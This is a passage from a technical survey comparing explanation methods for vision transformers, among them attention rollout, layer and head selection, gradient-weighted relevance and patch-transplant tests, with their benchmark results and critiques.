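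Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the trained model would never compute the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text while leaving the rest of the model fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, which was harder. They also showed that on some of the datasets, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those datasets aren't very useful for testing whether attention explains anything. A simpler model without a recurrent network did better with the learned weights than with the artificial ones, which suggests that the learned weights contain information about the words' importance.

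Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Attention fails if an explanation must be the only possible account of a prediction, but it may pass if an explanation can be one plausible account that a person can follow. Neither definition guarantees faithfulness, which is what matters for the patch of water. Neither side tested the problem raised by the storage case, where the weights may correctly show which token [CLS] read from, but the picture drawn from them can still mislead because the token no longer stands for the pixels at its position.

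### A test with planted cues

One can tell the three cases apart by building images in which the answer is known. The following design combines methods from the experiments above but doesn't come from a published source.

A researcher could test this by pasting outlined objects onto new backgrounds, adding a small coloured square to each background, and fine-tuning two copies of a model that has high-norm tokens, such as OpenCLIP. In copy A's training images, each class has its own colour, so the square predicts the label, while in copy B's the colours are random. The researcher then changes the colour in the test images. If copy A's prediction follows the colour, copy A uses the square, and a faithful map has to highlight it. The square is irrelevant to copy B, so a map that highlights its pixels as important is wrong. To create a known case of the model storing information in the background,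 the researcher can use the method of Jiang and colleagues to move copy B's high-norm tokens to a chosen patch of plain background.

For each bright background patch, make two separate changes. Replace its pixels with background from another image, or keep the pixels and replace the patch's vector halfway through the network with one from an image of another class:

| Case | New pixels | New vector |
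| --- | --- | --- |
| Method error | Prediction stays | Prediction stays |
| Storage | Prediction stays | Prediction changes |
| Scenery | Prediction changes | Prediction usually changes |

A patch that only absorbs spare attention would correctly count as method error here, because swapping one image's vector for another's makes no difference. The test should replace all bright background patches together, because several may store the same information. It should also repeat the swap at different layers, since [CLS] may already have received the patch's information by halfway through the network. Measuring the change in the class score is better than checking only whether the predicted class changes, because the object may be enough to keep the prediction the same even when the background contributed.

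## Does choosing layers and heads more carefully help?

In August 2026, Im and colleagues plotted the [CLS] attention in all 12 layers of DeiT-Tiny for one photograph of a polecat. The attention was noisy in the early layers, focused on the animal in the middle layers, and shifted to patches of background in the last ones. They think this explains why both of the usual maps go wrong, because raw attention shows the late shift and rollout accumulates the early noise.

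One photograph is weak evidence, but Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in CLIP's late layers. If the pattern is common, the obvious remedy is to keep only the middle layers. However, the layer-selection methods below all cut early layers and keep the last one.

### Starting rollout halfway

Layer-selective rollout is ordinary rollout that multiplies the attention maps from only a range of layers. To find the range, Im and colleagues fixed the end at layer 12 and varied the start. For each start, they used the rollout scores from DeiT-Tiny to select the top 60, 80 or 100 of 196 patches. DeiT-III-Large, which has about 50 times as many parameters, then classified the image from those patches alone. Accuracy was generally highest when the product started at layer 7. The same search gave layer 7 for DeiT-Base and layer 5 for DeiT-Small.

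Patches chosen using these ranges gave higher accuracy than patches chosen using raw attention or full rollout, at least for the patch counts that Im and colleagues focus on. A version of rollout that also uses gradients did about as well. They plot the comparisons as curves and don't give an average gain.

Keeping the drifting last layers did no harm, possibly because they carry little weight. Rollout's weights halve with each later layer, so a product that starts at layer 7 puts 75% of its weight where tokens attended in layers 7 and 8, and less than 5% where they attended in layers 11 and 12. The last layers can still influence which tokens' attention in layers 7 and 8 counts. But the method may work largely because its result is close to a middle-layer map. Varying the layer where the product ends could test this.

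The accuracy test measures whether the chosen patches are enough for a different and much better model, not what DeiT-Tiny relied on. That model classifies 86.8% of full images correctly, compared with 72.2% for DeiT-Tiny. Also, since DeiT-Tiny keeps 31% to 51% of the patches, their order within that set doesn't affect the result.

Outlining the object well isn't enough for this task. In the example images, full rollout concentrated mostly on the main object, while the layer-selective maps covered the object and some of its surroundings. Yet Im and colleagues report that full rollout's patches give lower accuracy than raw attention's unless one keeps very few.

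### Averaging the last few layers

An average gives every layer in its range equal weight, so it is easier to tell which layers matter. Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tried averages over the last $K$ layers of MCTformer in *Multi-class Token Transformer for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. MCTformer is a DeiT-Small that replaces the single [CLS] token with a separate class token for each of the 20 object classes in VOC 2012. Training on image labels ties each token to its class, so the token's attention row gives a map for that class.

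As $K$ grew, the maps spread too far beyond the objects. As it shrank, they missed more of the objects. The best compromise was $K=3$, with a mean IoU of 47.2% on the training photographs. (This is an average over the 20 classes and the background, so one can't compare it with the two-region scores from earlier.)

The method of computing class scores also had a large effect. MCTformer averages the entries of a class token's final vector to get that class's score. When Xu and colleagues used the largest entry instead, the mean IoU of the attention maps fell to 26.8%, and with a learned linear layer it was 41.5%.

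They then improved the map by multiplying it with the patches' own attention, in the opposite direction from rollout. Let $a_k$ be the class token's weight on patch $k$, and $A_{ik}$ the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $k$. Leaving out the residual connection, the two products are

$$m^{\text{rollout}}_i=\sum_k a_k A_{ki},\qquad m^{\text{refined}}_i=\sum_k A_{ik}\,a_k .$$

Rollout passes a patch's score on to the patches it attended to. The refinement gives each patch an average of the scores of the patches it attended to. In the first three-token example, the last layer gave the object patch F a weight of 0.6 and the background patch B a weight of 0.2. F attended equally to both patches, while B gave 0.2 to F and 0.8 to itself. Rollout therefore gives F 0.34 and B 0.46, so the background scores higher. The refinement gives F 0.40 and B 0.28, which keeps the object's score higher.

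In MCTformer, this step raised the mean IoU from 47.2% to 55.2%. It is a sensible way to fill in an object's outline if patches of the same object attend to each other. But a patch can now get a high score for attending to patches that the class token used, even if no information flowed from it to the class token, so the score no longer indicates where the class token's information came from.

### Skipping the first half

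Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, propose a fixed rule that doesn't require a search for each model. Take any explanation method $\mathcal A$, apply it to the part of the network from layer $\ell$ to the end, and add up the results for every $\ell$ in the second half:

$$m=\sum_{\ell=\lceil L/2\rceil+1}^{L}\mathcal A(f_\ell)(\mathbf z_{\ell-1}).$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network from layer $\ell$ onwards, and $\mathbf z_{\ell-1}$ is the table of token vectors that enters it. In a 12-layer model, the sum runs from layer 7 to layer 12. With plain attention weights, this method replaces rollout's product with a sum of the layers' maps. Each term leaves out the mixing in the layers before its own, as rollout does when it starts at a late layer.

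Mehri and colleagues arrived at the rule by dropping early layers one at a time. Two starting points stood out, the middle layer and layer 1, so removing more early layers doesn't seem to improve the maps steadily.

The tests covered two ImageNet models on 5,000 images and an X-ray model on 2,000, and they removed patch tokens entirely instead of blacking out pixels. For plain attention, skipping the first half of the layers worked best, ahead of rollout. But GlobEnc, which comes from research on text and includes more of each layer's computation, did best when summed over all layers. Combining the rule with DecompX, which traces the contents of token vectors through the whole network, gave the best results overall, leading on every test except the insertion tests on one model.

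The comparison also shows that multiplying layer maps can be fragile. Rollout with ALTI, another method from research on text, produced maps that were almost entirely zero on ViT-Base and did worse than random there, but it was competitive on the larger model. Rollout with plain attention can't produce all-zero maps because the rows of each attention map always sum to 1.

### Different layers for outlines and for faithfulness

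The ablation in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (March 2026) is especially useful because it tests the last layer alone. The paper's method, BiCAM, sums maps that combine attention with value vectors and gradients. The results below are for ViT-Base on VOC 2012. Faithfulness is the area under the curve when the lowest-scoring parts of the image are removed first, minus the area when the highest-scoring parts are removed first, so higher is better.

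| Layers in the sum | IoU | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| 5–12 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 9–12 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| 12 | 0.149 | 0.350 |

Leaving out the first four layers gave the best IoU, but the map with all 12 layers was slightly more faithful. The three combined maps had similar faithfulness, and all were clearly more faithful than the last layer alone. Combining several layers therefore improved faithfulness, but the choice of layers made little difference to it.

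The IoU differences may partly come from the paper's fixed threshold, since IoU depends on how brightness is distributed. Pixel accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% in all four rows. BiCAM also divides the query–key scores by a temperature before the softmax, which makes the weights more even. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 cut the IoU from 0.370 to 0.105. Raising it to 3 cut the IoU to 0.206, even though that setting had the highest faithfulness (0.490). The better IoU for layers 5–12 is therefore only weak evidence that the early layers highlight the wrong places.

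Layer selection also doesn't explain BiCAM's lead over rollout. On VOC images with two classes, rollout's faithfulness was 0.148, far below BiCAM's even when BiCAM used all 12 layers. The lead must come mostly from the gradients, the value vectors or the use of a sum.

### Do the methods agree on which layers to keep?

| Method | Model | Best layers | Combination | Judged by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
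| Layer-selective rollout | DeiT-Tiny, DeiT-Base | 7–12 | Product | Accuracy of a larger model |
| Layer-selective rollout | DeiT-Small | 5–12 | Product | Accuracy of a larger model |
| MCTformer | DeiT-Small with class tokens | 10–12 | Average | Object masks |
| SkipPLUS | Three models | Second half | Sum | Token removal and object masks |
| BiCAM | ViT-Base | 5–12 | Sum | Object masks |
| BiCAM | ViT-Base | 1–12 | Sum | Patch removal |

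The papers broadly agree that the earliest layers don't help to outline an object, but they agree less about the rest than their ranges suggest. Rollout from layer 5 puts 75% of its weight where tokens attended in layers 5 and 6, while the best MCTformer average leaves out every layer before layer 10. These are nearly opposite choices for the same basic architecture, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because MCTformer's extra training and its class tokens may have changed what the late layers attend to.

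The choice of starting layer probably doesn't carry over to models trained in other ways. With plain attention, the halfway rule would probably do badly on Li and colleagues' CLIP model, because it would keep the layers where attention drifts to the background. Even among the DeiT models, which have the same depth and similar training, the best starting layer varied between 5 and 7.

A 12-layer model has only 78 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so one could try them all, including those that stop before the last layer. Choosing the score for comparing them is harder, because BiCAM's best range depends on which score is used.

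### Weighting heads by their gradients

Choosing layers still leaves a plain average over the heads within each layer. Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, replace it with a weighted one:

1. Run the image through the model and take the score of the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every attention weight.
3. For each head, add up the absolute values of its gradients (the L1 version), or take the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 version). Call the result $G_h$.
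4. Set the head's weight to $w_h=G_h/\sum_k G_k$.
5. Apply these weights to the heads' attention matrices and carry out a form of rollout.

If three heads have totals of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A weight reflects how sensitive the class score is to a head, but not the direction of the effect, so a head whose attention lowers the score for "dog" can count as much as one that raises it.

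GMAR's published algorithm computes one weight per head number and uses it in every layer, although head 3 in layer 5 has no special connection to head 3 in layer 6. It also adds the identity matrix after each multiplication, so the update is $R\bar A_\ell+\alpha I$ instead of $R(\bar A_\ell+I)$, where $\bar A_\ell$ is the weighted attention and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the residual term. Multiplying this out leaves only unbroken runs of layers, so a path that uses the attention of layers 1 and 3 but skips layer 2 is missing. Part of the difference between GMAR and rollout may therefore come from the residual term, not the head weights.

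Jo and colleagues tested a ViT-Large on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Average drop is how much the model's confidence falls when its input is limited to what the map highlights, and average increase is the percentage of images for which confidence rises.

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
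| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |

GMAR improved on rollout in all four tests, though only by 0.2 points in insertion. Grad-CAM still did better than GMAR on average increase and deletion. Jo and colleagues show example images in which GMAR looks more focused, but they didn't compare the maps with object outlines, so we can't tell from the scores whether GMAR highlights less background.

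### Learning a weight for every head

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *WeakTr*, avoid the problem with head numbers by giving every head in every layer its own weight. DeiT-Small has 12 layers with 6 heads each, so there are 72 weights. For each image, WeakTr takes the largest value of each output feature of a head across all tokens. A small network turns these values into a preliminary weight for the head, and another small network adjusts the 72 weights jointly. The combined attention is then a literal weighted sum:

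$$\hat A=\frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=1}^{72}w_i A_i .$$

WeakTr multiplies the class tokens' part of $\hat A$ by a coarse class map that it computes from the final patch vectors. It then smooths the result with the patches' attention, as MCTformer does. The model also predicts the classes from the finished map, and if that prediction is wrong, training adjusts the head weights along with the rest of the network. Training uses image labels but no masks.

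Zhu and colleagues compared this with MCTformer's equal weighting, not with rollout:

| VOC 2012 training photographs | Precision | Recall | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 75.0 | 77.9 | 61.7 |
| Learned weights | 77.0 | 83.8 | 67.2 |

The learned weights mostly helped the map cover more of each object. Precision rose by 2 points, so the map was only slightly better at excluding pixels outside the object.

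The 5.5-point gain in mean IoU probably doesn't come from the weights alone. WeakTr refines its maps during training and learns from the result, while MCTformer refines them only afterwards. The gain also depends on the width of the network that adjusts the weights. Across five widths, the mean IoU ranged from 63.8% to 67.2%, and the reported result uses the best one. Zhu and colleagues compared the widths on the same photographs, so the masks influenced the final method, though not through training.

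### Filtering each head separately

RFEM, the method in *There is More to Attention* (October 2025), keeps the heads apart until the end:

1. For each head number $h$, multiply the matrices $A_{\ell,h}+I$ over all layers. ViT-Base gives 12 combined matrices $R_h$.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the entries in $R_h$. Set entries of at least $\mu_h+K\sigma_h$ to 1 and all others to 0.
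3. Multiply each filtered matrix by the largest entry that $R_h$ had before filtering, and add them up. The [CLS] row gives the map.

Combining the layers by head number is hard to justify. Renumbering the heads within a layer, together with their output weights, would leave the network's predictions unchanged but could completely change RFEM's map. Rollout doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the layers' head averages is the same as averaging the products over every way of choosing one head per layer. ViT-Base has $12^{12}$ such choices, about 9 trillion, and RFEM uses 12 of them.

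The threshold also fails to filter out nearly flat heads, because it depends on each head's own spread. If a head is flat except for a little normally distributed noise, then with $K=1$ about 16% of its entries pass the threshold and become 1, however small the noise is. Only the weighting in step 3 can make such a head count for less, and it favours heads with a bright peak, whether the peak is on the object or the background.

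The paper compares RFEM with rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings (MexCulture), using eye-tracking data for 284 of them. It also uses 1,000 everyday photographs from SALICON, for which people's mouse movements stand in for their gaze.

| Test | Rollout | RFEM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MexCulture, correlation with gaze | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| MexCulture, insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 |
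| MexCulture, deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| SALICON, correlation with gaze | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| SALICON, insertion (higher is better) | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| SALICON, deletion (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.323 |

On the buildings, RFEM agreed better with people and did slightly better on the perturbation tests. On SALICON, its maps were more like human gaze, but insertion and deletion changed by only 0.001, less than the standard error of each average. RFEM also beat rollout in a perturbation test on 5,000 ImageNet images, scoring 8.05, compared with 1.26 for a map with one bright spot at the centre.

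Values of $K$ between 0.5 and 1 worked best on the buildings. People also look at signs, faces and other objects, so their gaze doesn't outline the object, and none of these scores directly measures how well the object is separated from the background.

### Is the result still an explanation?

Tuning the weights with masks can hide the failure that a user wants to find. If a model recognises ships by the water around them, weights chosen to outline ships as well as possible would be low for the heads that attend to water. The map would then highlight only the ship, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the model relies on the water.

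This is not a problem for someone who needs outlines. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues built their methods to produce training masks for segmentation networks, and the best such network in *WeakTr* reaches a mean IoU of 78.5% on the VOC validation photographs. Both methods use attention as an input to segmentation, and one should judge them as segmentation tools.

The more flexible the tuning, the more it can hide. Choosing one starting layer for all images leaves few options, so it can't easily remove a particular cue from a particular image. WeakTr's 72 weights change with every image, so they could do this much more easily.

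Image labels are less of a problem than masks because they don't indicate where the object is. Training on them can therefore also give a high weight to a head that recognises ships by the water. WeakTr even computes a class score from its map, so the map directly affects one prediction. But Zhu and colleagues changed the network through training, so that score doesn't explain why the original DeiT-Small classified a photograph as "ship".

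GMAR computes its weights from the gradients of the model it explains, without labels or masks. Its explanation is crude, but it still explains that model's prediction. For the layer methods, a reasonable safeguard is to choose the range of layers by removing tokens from the input of the model being explained, and to compare the map with object outlines only afterwards, on different images. If the map then also fits the objects better, that improvement can't come from tuning the range to match the outlines.

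## What do gradients, token values and graph cuts add?

Weighting a whole head or layer brightens or dims all of its patches together. If a head attends to both a dog and the grass around it, no head weight can keep the dog and drop the grass. Separating them takes information about individual patches that attention weights don't contain, such as what a patch passed on or how the class score changes in response to it.

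### A gradient for every attention weight

The class-specific method of Chefer and colleagues, which served as the yardstick in the score tables, replaces every attention weight with a number that depends on the class:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0. Pass this relevance back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until every attention weight in every layer has a share.
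2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix and multiply the layers together, as in rollout.

If $\Lambda_{\ell,h}$ contains the relevances for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\nabla A_{\ell,h}$ the gradients, and $H$ is the number of heads, the result is

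$$E_\ell=\frac1H\sum_{h}\bigl(\nabla A_{\ell,h}\odot\Lambda_{\ell,h}\bigr)^{+},\qquad C=(I+E_L)(I+E_{L-1})\cdots(I+E_1),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $+$ sets negative entries to zero. The [CLS] row of $C$ gives the map.

The gradient adds information from the value vectors. In the last layer, the gradient for the weight on token $j$ is $u_j\cdot g_c$, which was +1 for the dog patch and −1 for the cat patch in the earlier example. The two patches had equal attention scores, but if both have positive relevance, step 3 keeps the dog and removes the cat. The filter isn't perfect, because it also keeps a token whose gradient and relevance are both negative, since their product is positive.

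Relevance isn't strictly proportional to what each input contributed. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. The rule for ordinary layers ignores the negative input and gives the others 0.6 and 0.2. Residual connections need a further correction. If one adds 101 and −100 to get 1, and that output has a relevance of 1, proportional division gives the inputs relevances of 101 and −100. Values this large soon dwarf all the other relevances. Chefer and colleagues rescale them so that each input gets about 0.5. This keeps the calculation stable, but the input that pushed the value down now has about as much positive relevance as the one that pushed it up.

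Relevance propagation alone also did badly. An older form, which continues all the way to the pixels, had a mean IoU of 32.89 on ImageNet-Segmentation, well below the 46.37 for raw attention. Its perturbation scores hardly changed with the class.

### What do the other layers add?

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time:

| Variant | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy | Highest scores hidden first (lower is better) | Lowest scores hidden first (higher is better) |
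| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 61.95 | 79.70 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights instead of gradients | 59.88 | 77.66 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last layer only | 59.93 | 78.32 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Layer 2 only | 39.06 | 60.30 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

With gradients and relevance, the last layer alone reaches a mean IoU of 59.93, compared with 55.42 for rollout over all 12 layers. Adding the other 11 layers raises the first score by only 2 points. Layer 2 alone does worse than raw attention, so class information doesn't make up for using an early layer.

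The benefit of combining layers thus depends greatly on what one combines:

| Measure | Gain from all layers, plain attention | Gain from all layers, weighted by gradient and relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean IoU | 9.05 | 2.02 |
| Pixel accuracy | 5.70 | 1.38 |
| Average precision | 4.52 | 0.78 |
| Highest scores hidden first | 3.94 | 0.98 |
| Lowest scores hidden first | 7.55 | 1.73 |

The gain shrinks to a quarter or less on all five measures. Much of rollout's advantage over raw attention therefore seems to come from making up for poor weights in the last layer, rather than from evidence found only in earlier layers. But the remaining gain is consistent, so the earlier layers add something.

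The product in step 4 may also work quite differently from rollout. Each row of rollout's attention matrices sums to 1, which is why long paths carry most of its weight, but the rows of $E_\ell$ can have any sum. If every row sums to 0.01, the single-layer terms in a 12-layer product total 0.12 and all longer paths together only 0.007. The method would then be almost a plain sum of 12 class-specific maps. Small row sums are likely, because the relevances of all attention weights in a layer have a net total of at most 1, spread over 12 heads with 38,809 entries each. It would be useful to test the sum against the product.

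This method traces the prediction and never compares patches with one another, so it has no way to fill in the parts of an object that the prediction didn't depend on.

### A class map inside rollout

In April 2026, the team behind GMAR turned from scoring heads to scoring patches. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, first compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and rescale it so that the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1. [CLS] always gets 1. With these values as $d_j$, they change each layer's matrix before multiplying the layers:

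$$T_{ij}=\frac{(A_\ell+I)_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j}{\sum_k (A_\ell+I)_{ik}\,d_i\,d_k}.$$

Jo and colleagues point out that the factor $d_i$ cancels, so only $d_j$ matters. In every layer, tokens pass more of their weight to the patches with higher Grad-CAM scores.

Layer 1 is the last factor in the product, and every path that enters patch $j$ there has the factor $d_j$. The patch's final score is therefore $d_j$ times a sum over those paths. If a patch's Grad-CAM score is 0, its final score is also 0, so the method can't recover a part of the object that Grad-CAM missed. The result is more like a Grad-CAM map refined by attention than an attention map corrected by gradients.

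The results for ViT-Base fit this description. Jo and colleagues used 800 ImageNet training images and measured how much of the model's confidence remained when only the top 10% of patches were visible. Class sensitivity compares the patch rankings for the predicted class and the runner-up. It is 0 when they are identical and 0.5 when they are unrelated. (The published formula, $1-\rho/2$, would give 0.5 for identical rankings, so the reported values probably come from $(1-\rho)/2$.)

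| Map | Confidence kept | Class sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 27.3% | 0.000 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 43.7% | 0.027 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.0% | 0.262 |
| Rollout, multiplied once by $d_j$ at the end | 62.9% | 0.252 |
| Decision-aware propagation | 63.3% | 0.259 |

Multiplying a finished rollout map by the Grad-CAM values does almost as well as inserting them at every layer. The insertion does clearly improve the agreement between the intermediate maps and the final one, from −0.13 to 0.87. But the same $d_j$ multiplies all of these maps, so they would agree better even if the Grad-CAM map were wrong.

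One variant in the ablation uses only $d_i$, which should cancel and leave ordinary rollout, with a class sensitivity of 0. The measured value was 0.198, so the code for that variant probably differs from the formula.

The method's performance also depends on the model. On ViT-Tiny it did worse than plain rollout in both deletion and insertion. Leem and Seo's Attention Guided CAM kept more of the confidence on ViT-Base (67.3%) but was less class-sensitive (0.110). Like the 2021 method, decision-aware propagation traces the prediction, though mostly through Grad-CAM. Jo and colleagues didn't compare the maps with object outlines, so it is unclear how much background the maps remove.

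The 2021 method's low class sensitivity in this table is a lesser concern, because the second-ranked class for one dog breed is often another breed, and both explanations should then highlight the same dog. It is more concerning that the method doesn't outperform rollout on every model. On ViT-Large, it kept 21% of the confidence while rollout kept 32%. Izadi and colleagues, however, found that it had a clear advantage over rollout in insertion and deletion on a ViT-Large model, but no advantage on DINOv2.

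### Measuring the residual connection

Rollout gives attention and the residual connection half of the weight each, and in language models, estimated weights made it agree much better with gradients. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, estimate this split for every image and layer. Their method, GradSkip, starts with a score for each patch in the last layer, the size of its gradient times the size of its activation. It then passes the scores $r_\ell$ back one layer at a time:

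$$r_{\ell-1}=\beta_\ell\,W_\ell^{\top}r_\ell+(1-\beta_\ell)\,r_\ell .$$

With $\beta_\ell=\tfrac12$ and the plain attention matrix as $W_\ell$, this is the rollout step. GradSkip changes both. To build $W_\ell$, it weights each head by a mixture of its gradients and how concentrated its attention is, then multiplies every entry by the length of the attended token's vector. It calculates $\beta_\ell$ by comparing a layer's output $O^\ell$ with its input $O^{\ell-1}$, each multiplied by the gradient:

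$$\beta_\ell=\frac{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\cdot O^\ell|}{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\cdot O^\ell|+\sum|\nabla O^\ell\cdot O^{\ell-1}|}.$$

Buratti and colleagues say that a layer that leaves its tokens nearly unchanged should send most of the relevance through the residual connection. The formula doesn't do this if $O^\ell$ is the layer's full output, which already includes the residual part. A layer that changes nothing then has $O^\ell=O^{\ell-1}$, so $\beta_\ell$ is ½, as in rollout. If the numerator contained only what the layer adds, $\beta_\ell$ would be 0.

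The formula for $W_\ell$ also contains the gradient at the token that reads, but scaling each row to sum to 1 cancels it, just as $d_i$ cancels in decision-aware propagation. Below the last layer, the class can therefore affect the map only through the head weights and $\beta_\ell$. GradSkip still traces the prediction, but it ignores signs, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it.

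Even so, GradSkip performed well on 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base. In the pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point is on the object, it succeeded on 86.8% of images, compared with 76.8% for the method of Chefer and colleagues. It also scored 0.45 against 0.29 on insertion minus deletion, where higher is better, and needed less than a fifth of the computation. MUTEX, which builds masks from the attention matrices and tests them on the model, scored 86.1% in the pointing game but needed 14 times as much computation as GradSkip.

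The score depends a lot on the settings. Buratti and colleagues chose them on the ImageNet validation set, which the test images also come from. Weighting the heads by gradients alone lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.35, and weighting them by concentration alone lowered it to 0.33. Both are still above 0.29, so tuning doesn't explain the whole lead. Their ablations vary the head weights but not $\beta_\ell$, so it's hard to tell whether measuring the residual connection helped.

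GradSkip may be a poor choice for models that store information in background patches. A token whose vector is ten times as long as the others gets ten times the weight in $W_\ell$ before rescaling, and a head that attends to only a few such tokens counts as highly concentrated. The tests covered only two classifiers, ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, so they don't show how GradSkip behaves on a large DINOv2.

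GradSkip's segmentation result also needs careful interpretation. Its mean IoU on ADE20K, a set of scenes with many labelled regions, was 0.371, compared with 0.147 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. However, the test marks the highest-scoring 75% of pixels as foreground. If it does this for every map, a region that covers 10% of a picture can't have an IoU above about 0.13.

### Following the vectors

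Gradients show how the class score would react to a small change. One can instead follow what each patch actually passed on. Consider one head that sends vectors from three patches to [CLS], with invented numbers and a class score for "dog" that equals the first entry of the sum:

| Patch | Attention weight | Value vector | Vector passed on | Its length | Contribution to "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
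| Sky | 0.6 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.2 | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 0.2 | (−3, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Attention weights make the sky brightest. Vector lengths correct this but can't separate the dog from the cat. The contributions in the last column separate the two animals and add up to the score of 0.2.

Extending this to a whole network requires splitting every token vector into parts, one for each input token. If $z_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part of token $i$'s vector that came from token $k$, the attention step is

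$$z'_{i\leftarrow k}=z_{i\leftarrow k}+\sum_h\sum_j A_{h,ij}\,\tilde z_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_h ,$$

where $\tilde z$ is the part after normalisation and $W_h$ contains the head's value and output maps. Rollout has the same structure, but with a single number in place of each vector. The attention step is exact once the weights and the normalisation's scale are fixed. The feed-forward sublayer is harder, because its activation function isn't linear. One can approximate it by a straight line that gives the right output for the current input. At the end, the classifier turns each part of the [CLS] vector into a positive or negative contribution to the class score.

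DecompX, developed for text, propagates token contents to the class score in this way. It gives one score per token for a chosen class, so it doesn't need rollout to combine layers. GlobEnc and ALTI, which Mehri and colleagues also tested, do need rollout because they produce a matrix for each layer, and they give the same map for every class.

Including more of the network didn't guarantee clean maps. DecompX's maps were noisy when Mehri and colleagues traced contributions from layer 1, and they improved considerably when the tracing started at a later layer. This is consistent with DecompX's strong results under the rule that skips the first half of the layers. However, a bright patch in those maps may mark information that came from another patch in the skipped layers.

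Large contributions that cancel could explain the noise. If two patches contribute 101 and −100, their sum is 1, but the map shows two extreme values. Like rollout, the decomposition treats attention weights as fixed, so it assigns little contribution to a patch of sky that affects the prediction only by changing where [CLS] attends. DecompX traces the prediction more completely than rollout does, but it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if a patch were missing.

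### Putting one patch into a blank image

CAAP, introduced in March 2026 by Izadi and colleagues, tests patches by changing the model's internal vectors:

1. Run the photograph and a plain white image through the model, and save the token vectors from every layer.
2. Take a patch and its immediate neighbours, a block of 3 by 3.
3. Run the white image again, but in the first two thirds of the layers, replace the vectors in this block with those from the photograph.
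4. Record the probability of the chosen class as the score of the middle patch, and repeat for every patch.

This tests whether the information at one place is enough alone to suggest the class. Using a separate [CLS] token for each patch allows all the tests to run in one pass.

The method stops after two thirds of the layers because the late layers mix background into the object's patches. In four 24-layer models, Izadi and colleagues found that attention within the object grew through the early layers, peaked around the middle, and then fell as attention from the object to the background rose. Rollout puts most of its weight on the first three layers, well before the object's patches attend most to each other.

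Average precision for the foreground and for the background shows how well the maps separate the two:

| Model | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues | Grad-CAM | CAAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Large | 27.7 / 61.8 | 38.7 / 72.6 | 52.8 / 78.8 | 63.4 / 83.4 |
| CLIP-Large | 37.8 / 68.3 | 51.0 / 75.3 | 53.3 / 75.3 | 66.4 / 84.9 |
| DINOv2-Large | 34.3 / 66.2 | 40.2 / 72.2 | 50.1 / 77.5 | 52.8 / 76.7 |
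| DeiT3-Large | 29.4 / 65.0 | 60.9 / 81.1 | 67.3 / 85.6 | 71.2 / 86.9 |

For a map that ranks patches at random, the foreground and background scores add up to roughly 100, whatever the object's size. Rollout's scores add up to 89.5 on ViT-Large and 94.4 on DeiT3, so it tends to rank background above the object in both models. On DeiT3, the brightest point in rollout's map was on the object in only 4 of 128 images, compared with 106 for CAAP. These results are much worse than rollout's results on ViT-Base, which suggests that its failure to separate the object from the background can be far more severe in larger models.

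CAAP had the highest foreground score on all four models. But on DINOv2, Grad-CAM and MUTEX had slightly higher background scores than CAAP, and CAAP's brightest point was on the object in only 41% of images. This may be because some background tokens contain a summary of the whole picture. Copying such a token into a white image would also copy the summary, so the patch would get a high score even if its own pixels showed only sky.

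Its 3 by 3 blocks also blur the edges, because a background patch next to the object gets credit for object patches in its block. Around an object of 3 by 3 patches, 16 background patches can get credit this way, more than the object's own 9. Yet testing single patches gave worse scores on the outlines and on the perturbation tests, probably because one patch rarely contains enough information. Izadi and colleagues also note that the method doesn't fully capture interactions. Two distant patches that suggest a class only together may each score low.

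CAAP measures the prediction directly and doesn't try to complete outlines, so its high localisation scores are better evidence that these models use the object than a clean outline from a grouping method would be.

### Weighting features, then cutting the image in two

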